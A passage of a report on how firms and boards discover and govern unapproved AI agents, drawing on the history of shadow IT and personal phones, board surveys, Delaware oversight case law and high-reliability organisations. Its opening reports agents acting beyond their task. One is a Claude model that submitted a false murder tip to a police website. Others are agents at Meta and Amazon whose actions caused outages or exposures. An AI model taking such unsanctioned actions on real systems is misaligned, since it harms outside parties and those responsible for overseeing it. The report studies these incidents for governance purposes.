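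Anthropic's case involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), and published its own report two days after that.

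The practical harm was small, since the tip had been marked as spam. The police still called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It isn't clear how much of the 81 days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

### What approval adds

Things went wrong at Meta and Amazon even though both had approved their agents. Approving a product determines whether staff may use it, but not what the agent can access through a particular employee's permissions or whether anyone checks its work before it takes effect.

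Approval did not clearly speed up discovery either. The incidents at Meta and AWS came to light quickly because they disrupted or exposed systems that the companies were watching, and a 13-hour outage would have drawn attention no matter who had chosen the tool. OpenAI and Anthropic had authorised their agents, but the damage was on somebody else's website and set off no alarm at either company. Many mistakes by an office agent would also set off no alarm. If the analyst's agent sent claims data to the wrong address, she might not notice, because her spreadsheet would still be ready on Monday morning.

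Approving an agent lets a firm change how staff use it, because a firm can apply rules only to agents it knows about. After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. After the March outages, it required a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Such rules take up senior staff's time, and Amazon has not published evidence that they work.

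An approved agent can also leave records that its owner can search. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by searching old runs. In the Vercel incident, the evidence was split between two companies, and the agent's maker did not learn which accounts the attacker had used until the other company told it. An insurer investigating an agent that an analyst ran on her personal subscription would have a harder time, because it would need her help to see the agent's records. But records are useful only if somebody reads them, and up to 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team documented what the company's records had captured.

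## How long did firms take to catch up with shadow IT and personal devices?

Firms took years to catch up with two earlier kinds of unapproved technology, personal phones and cloud software (software used over the internet). The dates for phones are better because a phone usually had to connect to a firm's email system to be much use for work, and the firm could count those connections.

### Phones at a global bank

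Gregory, Kaganer and colleagues followed a large bank, which they call GlobalBank, from 2013 to 2017 and used interviews to reconstruct earlier years (*IT Consumerization and the Transformation of IT Governance*, 2018).

In 2002 the bank bought BlackBerry phones for selected employees after senior business managers asked for them. The IT department restricted some features, and when users complained, it replied that the phones were secure. That answer was no longer enough after Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. A few employees began using their own devices and apps at work, and colleagues who noticed asked for the same. Business managers now told the IT department to make the new phones secure if they weren't already.

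The IT department first cut off access to services such as Gmail, because employees were sending files between their work and private email accounts despite having signed a user agreement. Outside tools kept spreading, and in 2010 the bank introduced a formal BYOD policy. Employees could read work email on their own phones if they accepted that the bank could delete its data from a lost phone and would block some popular apps, including Skype.

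If the first personal iPhones arrived soon after the launch, the bank therefore took about three years to reach a working control. It probably discovered the practice much sooner, because employees were asking for the phones openly. Gregory and colleagues don't report when the board heard, but some of the pressure for change came from senior business managers, who had asked for both the BlackBerrys and the BYOD policy.

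### Intel's yearly count

Many firms began by banning personal devices. Bitpipe's *Smart Policies for Personal-Liable Smartphones* (2010), a listing for a supplier's white paper, describes IT departments that had traditionally kept personal smartphones off the corporate network, and users who had started to push back. According to IBM's *The New Workplace* (2011), most employees were bringing their own devices to work, often without explicit approval. IBM's services division, which published the paper, stood to gain from the trend.

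The chip maker Intel began letting employees read work email on their own smartphones in 2010 (Intel, 2012). Baca and Beiser (2011), in *A Roadmap for Connecting Smart Phones to the Intel Wi-Fi Network*, count 140 personally owned handheld devices with access to company data in 2009 and 8,600 in 2010. The number was about 17,000 in 2011 (GCN, 2012) and 23,500 at the end of 2012, according to eWeek's *Intel 2012 Performance Report Emphasizes a Changing Environment*. It therefore rose about sixtyfold in 2010, doubled in 2011 and grew by 38% in 2012, much like an S-curve.

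These figures cover only devices that Intel had approved, so they would miss an employee who forwarded work email to a private account in 2009, as people did at the bank. The jump in 2010 shows how fast people take up an official route when they already own the device, but we can't use it to estimate how many had been breaking the rules before.

Intel controlled the phones by limiting what they could reach. In mid-2011 a personal phone could get email, calendars and contacts through a gateway, but couldn't join the office Wi-Fi. Baca and Beiser planned to extend this with three levels of trust. A fully trusted device, such as a laptop Intel owned and managed, would have access to every server. A partly trusted one, such as a phone Intel could wipe remotely, would reach the internet and a few internal services. Any other device would reach only the internet. The levels could apply to tablets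 and personal laptops too, so Intel wouldn't need new rules for each kind of device.

Intel also aimed to decide within two weeks of a new device going on sale whether to allow it, GCN reports. Meeting that target would have shortened the wait for approval from years to days.

The bank and Intel both opened an official route for personal devices in 2010, three years after the iPhone's launch. Other firms may have been slower but left less evidence, since a firm still debating whether to allow personal phones in 2012 had little reason to publish its numbers or invite researchers in.

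*Exploring the Shadows* (Györy, Cleven and colleagues, 2012), a paper on shadow IT, describes a smaller organisation, Napa County in California, which has about 1,300 staff. When some of them began insisting on using their own devices, the chief information security officer chose to make the devices comply with regulations rather than enforce a ban. He installed software that gave staff secure access to the county's systems from any device. The county reportedly raised productivity and cut costs, but this comes from a case study by Good Technology, which supplies such software.

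IT departments could know that staff used their own devices without knowing how many did. Györy and colleagues cite a 2011 study by the research firm IDC, for the IT company Unisys, in which IT departments misjudged the number of employees using consumer devices for work by nearly 50%. They take this as a sign that IT departments had lost touch with their users, which suggests the guesses were too low.

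By then the debate was moving from whether to allow personal devices to how to allow them. Harris, Ives and Junglas (2012), in *IT Consumerization*, called consumer devices and applications "pervasive" at work and examined how organisations tried to limit security risks and duplicated systems while getting the benefits. Cisco, which sells network equipment, estimated there were 198 million BYOD devices in six countries in 2013 and forecast 405 million by 2016.

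### Cloud software has no clear end date

Cloud software is harder to date, because surveys usually asked about shadow IT as a whole. Blue Prism, which sold IT services, sponsored a 2007 survey of 650 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, and 67% said their company had shadow IT. The true share was probably higher, because some of the others may not have known about it.

Twelve years later, chief information officers (CIOs), who run IT departments, still had a poor idea of how much shadow IT their firms had. Canale and Soulis quote the 2019 review of shadow IT research described earlier, which concluded that its extent was "vastly underestimated by CIOs". They also cite a Gartner estimate that 41% of employees acquired, modified or created technology outside the IT department's view in 2022. Firms knew they had shadow IT long before they knew its extent, and many probably still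 don't know.

Györy and colleagues cite a 2003 report by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton that mentioned a lack of clearly enforced policies as a possible cause of shadow IT. Software that looks for unknown cloud services on a firm's network could have helped firms catch up sooner, but these studies don't show when firms began to use it.

Even academic research lagged. When Györy and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed work on shadow IT for their 2012 paper, they found three publications.

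Firms sometimes deliberately let groups bypass the IT department. At GlobalBank, a manager spent two years trying to get IT leaders to respond to customers who wanted better digital services. The leaders said they might have capacity in another two years, and the manager quit. Senior managers then let some groups, including the mobile banking group, work directly with outside developers. The head of the mobile banking group said it could now produce results in two weeks.

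### How the bank changed its rules

These exceptions helped change how the bank governed IT. Under the old system, business departments submitted requests and the IT department built, owned and controlled the software. One senior manager explained that writing more rules for this system would not have worked, because the bank had thousands of applications and nobody could have known what to do if every combination of them had its own policy.

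From 2013 the bank turned its core systems into a catalogue of services, each with a description of its inputs, its outputs and how staff could combine it with others. Teams of business and IT staff could build on these services without asking the IT department each time. The bank built its rules into the platform, so teams that followed the platform's standards also followed the policy. It checked the quality of the teams' output more than how they worked.

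Gregory and colleagues attribute this change mainly to the bank's customers, who expected its services to be as easy to use as Google's or Apple's. Managers thought the BYOD policy, which made small changes to the existing rules, had largely dealt with employees' phones. If phones had been the only pressure, the bank might have stopped there. The new system took until 2017, a decade after the iPhone's launch, and a senior manager admitted that some colleagues still hadn't fully accepted it.

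### What firms did with the systems they found

A firm that discovers a shadow system has to decide what to do with it. *Leaving the Shadow* (Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2020) traced 27 such systems at organisations based in Germany and Switzerland, mostly through interviews in 2015 and 2016 with people who had built, used or overseen them.

| What the firm did | Number of systems | Usual circumstances |
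|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a new system | 11 | It had serious faults, but the firm needed the work it did |
| Left it with the business department | 8 | It worked well, and the IT department was weak or the rules were loose |
| Moved it to the IT department | 4 | It worked well, many people used it, and the rules were strict |
| Phased it out without a replacement | 4 | It had serious faults, and the work wasn't important |

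The faults were either technical, such as outdated software and poor connections to other systems, or social, such as dependence on one employee or on a supplier that might disappear. Of the 15 systems firms dropped, 14 had both kinds. Of the 12 they kept, ten had neither and two had only technical faults.

A subsidiary of one recycling firm hired a consultant to set up a GPS system for routing trucks because the IT department had neither the resources nor the will to do it. The software platform was soon out of date, and the company developing the system went bankrupt. The system was already in the trucks by the time the IT department got involved, and the firm phased it out.

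Firms also found widely used systems harder to drop. They kept six of the eight because other work had come to depend on them. If this applies to agents, a firm that discovers one late may find it much harder to remove.

Trust between departments affected how a replacement went. At an IT services firm, an employee had built a database for planning work, but its structure was chaotic and only that employee understood it. The firm kept the employee's knowledge by involving them in building the replacement. At other firms, the IT department replaced a system against its users' wishes, and the two sides remained distrustful afterwards.

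These results help explain why firms made different choices, but the proportions may not be typical. The researchers asked people for cases they considered critical or revealing, and covered only systems that people were willing to discuss. For most systems they relied on one person who already knew the outcome, and someone explaining why a firm scrapped a system will naturally remember its faults.

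The study also didn't track systems over time, so we can't tell how old they were when firms found them. According to Fürstenau and colleagues, firms often discover shadow systems during a reorganisation or a big IT project, or when the systems break. A firm that relies on such events may take years to find one.

### Risk to suppress or innovation to channel?

Researchers and IT managers disagree about whether a firm should try to prevent shadow IT or make use of it. Györy and colleagues interviewed CIOs or other managers at ten Swiss and German organisations and found three approaches. Some organisations tried to control all IT centrally, others allowed freedom within limits, and one university department largely left choices to users.

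The case for control is that a firm can't secure, support or audit what it doesn't know about. A CIO at a car company argued that guaranteeing compliance required control of every IT budget. The CIO of a government body had dismissed two people that year for installing their own software. The managers named data security, duplicated work and the loss of long-term support as the main risks. They have direct experience of these problems but also an interest in keeping control.

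Györy and colleagues cite work by Panko that put the average error rate in staff-made spreadsheets above 90%, which probably means the share of spreadsheets with at least one error. This shows that home-made tools are often wrong, but not that an IT department's tools would have fewer mistakes. Companies that sold security products often sponsored the surveys that named rule-breaking employees as a major security threat.

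By contrast, the head of IT at the university department called shadow IT the department's main source of innovation. A bank in the same study had budgeted for taking over employees' scripts that became critical to the business. SCDI's *New paper on shadow innovation* (2020), an announcement by a research centre, goes further and argues that governance is "in essence" designed to counteract innovation and pushes it into the shadows. Silic, Silic and Oblakovic complain that earlier research had mostly explored the negative effects of shadow IT.

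Intel estimated that personal devices saved about 5 million hours of work in 2012, according to eWeek. TahawulTech's *BYOD on the rise at Intel* reports a saving of 57 minutes per employee per workday. The two figures agree if only people in the programme saved time, since 5 million hours divided among 23,500 devices is about 213 hours per device, or 57 minutes a day for 224 days.

Nearly an hour a day is a lot for a phone that in 2011 gave access to little more than email and a calendar. Intel's *Maintaining IT Security while Allowing Personal Hand-Held Devices in the Enterprise* (2010) includes the number of emails employees sent among its measures of productivity, but people can send more emails without getting more done. The estimate also concerns a programme that Intel had approved, so it is evidence for offering an official route, not for letting people ignore the rules.

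Györy and colleagues did part of their research in the interest of Salesforce, a seller of cloud software that benefits when business departments can buy their own. But their interviews also show that most organisations combined the two positions, depending on what employees wanted to use:

| | Users decide | Users decide, with close monitoring | IT department decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts and macros | 3 | 6 | 1 |
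| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Software | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Web services | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The paper leaves two organisations unclassified on web services. A financial company with strict software rules let its designers have Macs, provided they looked after the computers themselves.

Firms judged 12 of the 27 systems good enough to keep, so removing them all would have destroyed useful work. Most of the other 15 had serious faults that nobody responsible for IT had been in a position to fix. I expect unapproved agents to be a similar mixture, though probably in different proportions.

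### How far the comparison holds for agents

Much of this history probably applies to agents. Firms are again underestimating how much unapproved technology they have, and employees' motives haven't changed much. Judging by the phone programmes, people quickly move to an official option if it gives them most of what they wanted. Intel's idea of limiting access by level of trust, regardless of the device's make, would suit agents because new ones appear faster than a firm can review them.

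But Intel's levels depended on how much it trusted the device. An analyst's company laptop would have been fully trusted, with access to every server. An agent she installs on it would share that access because it works through her account. A personal phone had to request a connection to the email system, but an agent on her laptop may not need a new connection.

Agents are also harder to tell apart from ordinary software. Canale and Soulis tested two detection rules based only on behaviour, such as whether a program connected to an outside service and ran commands. Both rules flagged every harmless program that behaved like an agent but used a service with no AI. Their own detector avoided these false alarms by also checking which service each program contacted.

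Agents can create more agents, which phones could not do. The closest precedent for what agents create is the scripts and macros that nine of the ten organisations in Györy and colleagues' study let employees write. That tolerance made sense when few employees could write a script and each one took time. If an agent can write one in minutes, the most lightly controlled category may become the largest, and under the compounding model described earlier it could grow out of control.

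Agents could make these tools either harder or easier to deal with once firms discover them. The IT services firm could ask the creator of its database how it worked, but an analyst who only described a task to an agent may not know how the resulting script does it. But a firm may be able to use an approved agent to read the script and build a replacement cheaply. In a 2026 McKinsey survey that Canale and Soulis cite, almost a third of respondents said their firm had decided not to buy a software product because staff could build it themselves with coding agents. Firms that rely on staff to do this will find it harder to argue that employees shouldn't build their own tools.

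Firms may catch up faster with well-known products. Naver and Danggeun were blocking OpenClaw about two weeks after it went viral, while GlobalBank took about three years to agree rules for personal phones. A home-made agent is more like the 27 shadow systems, and a firm may not find it until it reorganises or an expected spreadsheet doesn't arrive.

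## Why do boards learn late, and what must they know?

The firms in the incidents described earlier don't seem to have published when their boards learned of them, so the best evidence on what boards know comes from surveys of directors and company filings. Most boards of large American companies now discuss AI, but there is little sign that many receive a list of the agents their firms run.

### What boards hear about AI

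The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a membership body for American directors, surveys directors of listed companies each year. In its *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), more than 62% of directors said they set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. In its announcement of the results, NACD (2025) added that the share of boards discussing AI routinely had more than doubled since 2023, but few boards had built AI into their governance structures, strategy or risk monitoring.

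A year later, NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) found gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need. Nearly all of the 192 respondents were independent directors, and most served companies with at least $1 billion in revenue (NACD, 2026). Independent directors don't work for the company, so they depend heavily on what managers and auditors tell them. People who join a directors' association and answer its questionnaire are probably more attentive than average, so boards in general may be worse informed.

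Larger companies are much more likely to disclose board oversight of AI. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) reports that 54% of S&P 100 companies, which are among the largest in the United States, described such oversight in their 2025 proxy statements, the documents sent to shareholders before annual meetings. ISS-Corporate, a governance adviser, puts the share at 22% of the S&P 500 and 6% of the broader Russell 3000. If both counts used the same definition, only about 14% of the S&P 500 companies outside the top hundred disclosed such oversight. In January 2026 data, ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* found such oversight at 245 of 3,048 American companies, or 8%.

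Far more companies warn investors about AI than say who on the board oversees it. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. The share disclosing board oversight is lower, but it may understate actual oversight because some boards may oversee AI without mentioning it in a filing. That share may also rise without any change in what boards do, because investors have asked for this disclosure. The Society for Corporate Governance (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 65% of American investors wanted companies to clearly disclose the board's role in overseeing AI.

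Figures on directors' AI expertise also call for caution. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that 37% of S&P 500 companies credited at least one director with AI experience in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. But each company decides what counts as AI experience, and companies cited it for only 5% of all directors.

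A company can have a committee, a policy and an expert but no inventory of its AI agents. Suppose the insurance company that employs the analyst has made its audit committee responsible for AI, published a policy on responsible use and recruited a director who once ran a software firm. It would do well in all these counts, but the committee might still not know about her agent or the 40 others.

Many firms also can't give their boards a full list of agents because they don't have one. In a survey described earlier, only about half of organisations kept any record of their agents. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026) reports two more vendor surveys. The first, by the security company Malwarebytes' ThreatDown business, found that 74% of organisations were running more AI tools than they expected. Organisations estimated that about a third of their employees used AI day to day, but the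 median was 58%. In the second, the access-security company Pathlock questioned 286 IT, compliance and security decision-makers in May 2026, and 51% of organisations weren't confident that they knew all their agents. At many firms, the board would therefore get too low a figure even if every manager passed it on unchanged.

### Why the news thins on the way up

The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) contains an unusually detailed record of bad news failing to reach a board. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, recalled all its products in 2015 after an outbreak of listeria bacteria in which three people died. A shareholder sued, using the company's own records. The table follows the shareholder's allegations as described in the decision, which the court had to accept as true at that stage of the case.

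| Date | What management knew | What the board's minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory reported listeria on the 20th and again on the 24th | Nothing about listeria at the meeting on the 29th |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three tests for other bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and a good report from the state's environmental regulator |
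| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, ten of them over the whole year | A sanitation audit that "went well" |
| 13–21 February 2015 | Texas health officials and the company's own swabs found listeria | Nothing about listeria at the meeting on the 19th |
| 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | The first discussion of the problem |

The board first discussed listeria 401 days after the first laboratory report in the table. In the meantime, it had heard about the good audit and the good report from the regulator. Managers choose what goes into a summary, and even an accurate summary can mislead by leaving things out.

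Ordinary summarizing could keep information about an agent from reaching the board, even if nobody were being selective. The security team's spreadsheet might have a row for the analyst's agent, with the account it uses and the folders it reads. The risk function may need only one line on unapproved software, and the audit committee may get a single page with cyber risk rated amber. Each summary is reasonable, because directors can't read thousands of rows, but the first one leaves out that the agent can open ten years of claims letters.

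Some problems never reach the board committee. On the route described earlier, news of the agent goes through five handoffs before the committee hears it. If four in five problems survived each handoff, the committee would learn of roughly a third of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If only three in five did, it would learn of roughly 8%. These rates are invented, and a problem that turns up in many departments has more chances to get through than a single stray script.

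Board demands for returns on AI also matter. *UK CIOs struggle to govern surge in business AI agents* (Salivio, 2026) reports a Harris Poll survey of 600 CIOs at large companies, including 75 in the United Kingdom. Dataiku, which sells software for building and governing AI, paid for the survey. Among the British CIOs, 85% said board pressure to show measurable returns on AI had increased since 2024, compared with 74% worldwide. Only 23% of the British CIOs could monitor all their agents in real time. If everyone answered both questions, at least 62% of them faced growing pressure for returns and couldn't monitor all their agents in real time.

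Real-time monitoring is a demanding test that even a firm with a complete list updated every week would fail. With 75 respondents, the 23% also has a margin of error of about ten points, and the survey cannot show that pressure for returns caused the poor monitoring. But a board that asks every quarter what AI has saved will get reports about savings. The analyst's agent would appear in them only as a benefit, if at all, because her team now finishes its claims figures sooner.

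Most of the British CIOs knew there was a problem, since 84% agreed that employees were creating agents and apps faster than IT could govern them. In the same survey, 84% said that problems with tracing or explaining what AI had done had delayed projects or kept them from going live. A CIO who is judged on adoption and tells the board that some agents are untraceable may therefore put at risk projects whose returns the board wants. Some directors may not welcome the warning either. In Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, 27% said their company was adopting AI too slowly. These pressures give managers reasons to stay quiet, but the surveys don't show how often they do.

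Often nobody has the job of answering the question. In The Conference Board's report, Andrew Jones finds that many companies are still working out "who owns oversight" and how issues are escalated. Responsibility is clearer at the largest companies. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have assigned AI oversight to a specific committee. The gap can also be below board level, where IT may count software licences, security may count incidents and HR may count people trained, while no one counts agents.

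Meeting schedules then add weeks of delay. In a survey by Diligent, which sells software to boards, 53% of directors said they don't often receive real-time data between meetings. If a committee meets every 13 weeks and the deadline for its papers is two weeks before each meeting, news that arrives at a random time waits an average of six and a half weeks for the deadline and another two for the meeting. If AI is on the agenda only at every second meeting, the average total wait rises from eight and a half weeks to 15. Such gaps may be common, because Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* found that about three-quarters of directors don't discuss AI every time they meet.

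A one-page report could avoid most of these losses. It would give the number of unapproved agents the firm found that quarter, how long after first use it found them, how many could reach customer data or make payments, and how many are still running and under whose name. It would also list the parts of the business the firm had not searched, since the count may be low only because nobody looked there.

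### The legal minimum in Delaware

Many American companies incorporate in Delaware, and its law governs their directors' duties wherever the company operates. The basic rule on oversight comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Prosecutors accused Caremark, a health-care company with about 7,000 employees and 90 branches, of paying doctors to refer patients. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff responsible.

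In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors with no cause for suspicion didn't have to run a "corporate system of espionage". Chancellor Allen, who decided *Caremark*, agreed that directors without grounds to suspect deception may assume their employees are honest. But he concluded that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an information and reporting system they judge adequate. He left the level of detail to them and accepted that no system would catch everything.

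Allen also made liability hard to establish. Directors who didn't know about the wrongdoing would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying to set up a reporting system. He called the shareholders' claims "extremely weak" and approved a settlement whose main benefit was a new compliance committee and closer supervision.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can breach the duty by completely failing to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. Either breach requires bad faith, so an honest but poor effort doesn't qualify. Many company charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) points out that this protection doesn't cover oversight claims, because bad faith breaches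 the duty of loyalty.

Blue Bell's directors allegedly made no effort to oversee food safety. The board had no committee for it, no schedule for discussing it and no rule that managers must report on it. In their defence, the directors pointed to the company's safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections. The Supreme Court answered that these showed only what managers were doing, and that the board had to try to set up its own system. It put particular weight on how central food safety was to a company that made little besides ice cream. The court let the suit continue but didn't find the directors liable.

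The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior managers who run a company. Shareholders accused the global head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court ruled that officers must try in good faith to set up information systems in their own areas and deal with red flags or report them upward. They also can't ignore credible evidence of law-breaking because it falls outside their area.

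The court dismissed the suit five weeks later, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). Under the "demand futility" rule, shareholders who want to sue on a company's behalf must ask the board to bring the case, or plead specific facts showing that the directors couldn't decide impartially.

A 2026 ruling on Boeing illustrates how hard it is to plead bad faith. A door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024. Workers had removed its bolts for a repair, never put them back and made no record, according to Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*. The shareholders spent 95 pages of their complaint on reports to the board that they regarded as warnings, but the court took those reports as a sign that directors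 were doing their job. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm represents Boeing, add in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the court accepted Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is".

Boeing's board received far more information than Blue Bell's, but no report could have covered bolts whose removal nobody had recorded, and no report can cover an agent that appears on no list. After this ruling, though, a record of problems and responses is more likely to help directors, so they can no longer excuse not asking about unapproved agents by saying that shareholders might later use a detailed report against them.

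Some claims do get further. *Caremark* suits had seemed to be getting easier for some years, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), and an earlier suit over safety at Boeing ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes a claim that survived in September 2025. But *2024 Caremark Developments*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, associates successful claims with egregious facts and extreme harm to the company, and few incidents with office agents have come close to that.

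### The disclosure rule

A second duty comes from the cyber disclosure rule mentioned earlier, issued by the American Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC (2023) requires listed companies to describe each year how they manage material cyber risks, what role management plays, and how their boards oversee those risks. The rule, as quoted in KPMG's *SEC Final Cybersecurity Rules*, requires companies to name any responsible committee and describe how it "is informed about such risks".

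The rule requires companies to describe their reporting but doesn't set a standard for it. A company whose committee gets one slide a year can comply by saying so. The rule could still help, because whoever writes the description may notice how little the committee is told.

Companies must also report material cyber incidents. According to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity*, an incident is an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the systems or the information on them. The definition could cover an unapproved agent that sends customer data to an outside service, and CB Financial did report such an application. It probably doesn't cover an agent that merely exists. The analyst's agent opens only emails she may read, so a company could argue that nothing is in jeopardy until data leaks.

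The rule may be repealed or narrowed. Free Writings & Perspectives reports that in April 2026 five banking and securities associations urged the SEC to rescind or narrow both the annual description and the incident reports. They argue that no other single risk has its own disclosure requirement like this. The SEC was seeking comments on its disclosure rules at the time, and Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* notes that Commissioner Uyeda has suggested streamlining the cyber section.

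### Do these duties reach unapproved agents?

No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI by May 2026, and *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) treats the question as unanswered. Other lawyers are more confident that the duty of oversight applies. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) says directors have duties to implement and monitor AI governance, particularly where AI is a "mission-critical risk", and the D&O Diary argues that boards must set up their own oversight of such risks. Law firms have an interest in persuading boards that they need advice, but *Marchand* supports the argument where AI is as central to a company as food safety was to Blue Bell.

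The case for a board duty to oversee office agents is usually weak. If an analyst's agent gets a spreadsheet wrong and her insurer sets aside too little money for claims, that is a business risk, over which directors have wide discretion. The case is stronger if the agent exposes customers' personal data, because the insurer may then be breaking the law, and directors have no discretion to allow that. Even so, a company whose audit committee gets regular reports on cyber risk already has a reporting system. A shareholder who complained that the system had never covered agents would be challenging its quality, which *Caremark* largely leaves to the directors.

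The board's legal position changes once it knows about unapproved agents. Suppose the security team tells the audit committee that it has found 200 that can read customer records, that this probably breaks privacy law, and that nobody is fixing it. If the committee heard this at four meetings in a row and did nothing, shareholders would have the beginnings of a red-flags claim. They probably wouldn't have one if the committee ordered a clean-up that went badly.

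The duty may therefore fall more heavily on the managers who can find the agents. A CIO who learned of those 200 agents and told nobody would have ignored a red flag in the CIO's own area. The *McDonald's* ruling forbids this, although shareholders would still have to prove bad faith. A head of security might owe the same duty if the company treats that person as an officer. The board would be safer, because the court also accepted that directors may rely in good faith on an officer when they have no reason to know that the officer is failing.

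## How do high-reliability organisations find out about unofficial practice?

Directors and managers can act on an unapproved agent only after somebody finds it or mentions it. High-reliability organisations are unusually good at getting people to mention things. They run hazardous operations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, with far fewer accidents than the hazards would suggest. Their staff often work in ways that no manual describes, so these organisations need to be able to notice when an unofficial practice is dangerous.

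### What happens on a flight deck

In 1984, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work every day but had few accidents, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. They went to sea with the US Navy, and *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what they saw on two aircraft carriers.

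An aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy, but the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations at once if something looks wrong. Officers may later review and even criticise the decision, but they don't penalise a sailor who was mistaken, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. A sailor who is only half sure therefore has little reason to stay silent.

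Aircraft carrier landings show how a crew catches an error that nobody admits to. Each aircraft stops by hooking a cable, and separate teams set four engines below deck by hand to match its weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can pull the hook out, and one set for too light an aircraft can let the plane roll off the end of the deck. Crews read the settings out over a shared channel, two other stations repeat them, and as many as a dozen people may be listening. Experienced listeners pay little attention to the words until something differs from what they expect.

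By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million engine settings, with no recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. Experienced sailors recalled six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. But according to a footnote in the paper, crews don't have to report a wrong setting that somebody corrects in time. A team can therefore make the same mistake every week, and have it caught each time, without any record that it keeps happening.

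New arrivals also expose odd habits. Almost the whole crew of an aircraft carrier changes about every forty months. Officers arriving from other ships question the carrier's practices, while long-serving petty officers defend tradition. Rochlin and colleagues think these arguments keep every detail under scrutiny, although they admit that constant turnover causes confusion and that hard-won improvements get lost.

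The Navy could not simply ban unofficial practice, because its manuals cover individual tasks but rarely how the tasks fit together. Crews learn the rest on the job, so much of what makes a carrier safe is unwritten. They have to sort the useful unwritten practices from the dangerous ones through their habits of watching and arguing.

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini extended the argument to air traffic control in their 1991 article *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. They found that people followed rank and procedure in quiet periods, but in busy ones decisions passed to whoever had the relevant skill. When one controller's screen filled with traffic, colleagues gathered round to watch it and point out conflicts. This probably worked because the controller did not have to ask for help or admit to struggling.

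### Five habits of attention

Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld turned these observations into five principles in a 1999 paper, which Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarises. Each principle describes something people do to keep small errors from growing. *Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) explains them using the example of a fire that got out of control. In May 2000, a crew at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico set out to burn 300 acres of dry vegetation to prevent a worse fire later. The fire burned 48,000 acres and destroyed 235 homes.

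*Preoccupation with failure* means treating any lapse as a sign that something else may be wrong. The 1999 paper describes a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier. The report grounded every aircraft, because a loose tool can wreck a jet engine, but the sailor received a commendation. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun sent champagne to an engineer who admitted a costly mistake. The paper also cites Amy Edmondson's 1996 finding that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them. A firm that starts asking about unapproved agents should expect the number reported to rise, and a low number may be the worse sign. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary from Finland's transport agency, warns that this constant unease is hard to sustain.

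The crew at Bandelier had a warning that fits this principle. Four planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks, and the agencies managing neighbouring land were nervous.

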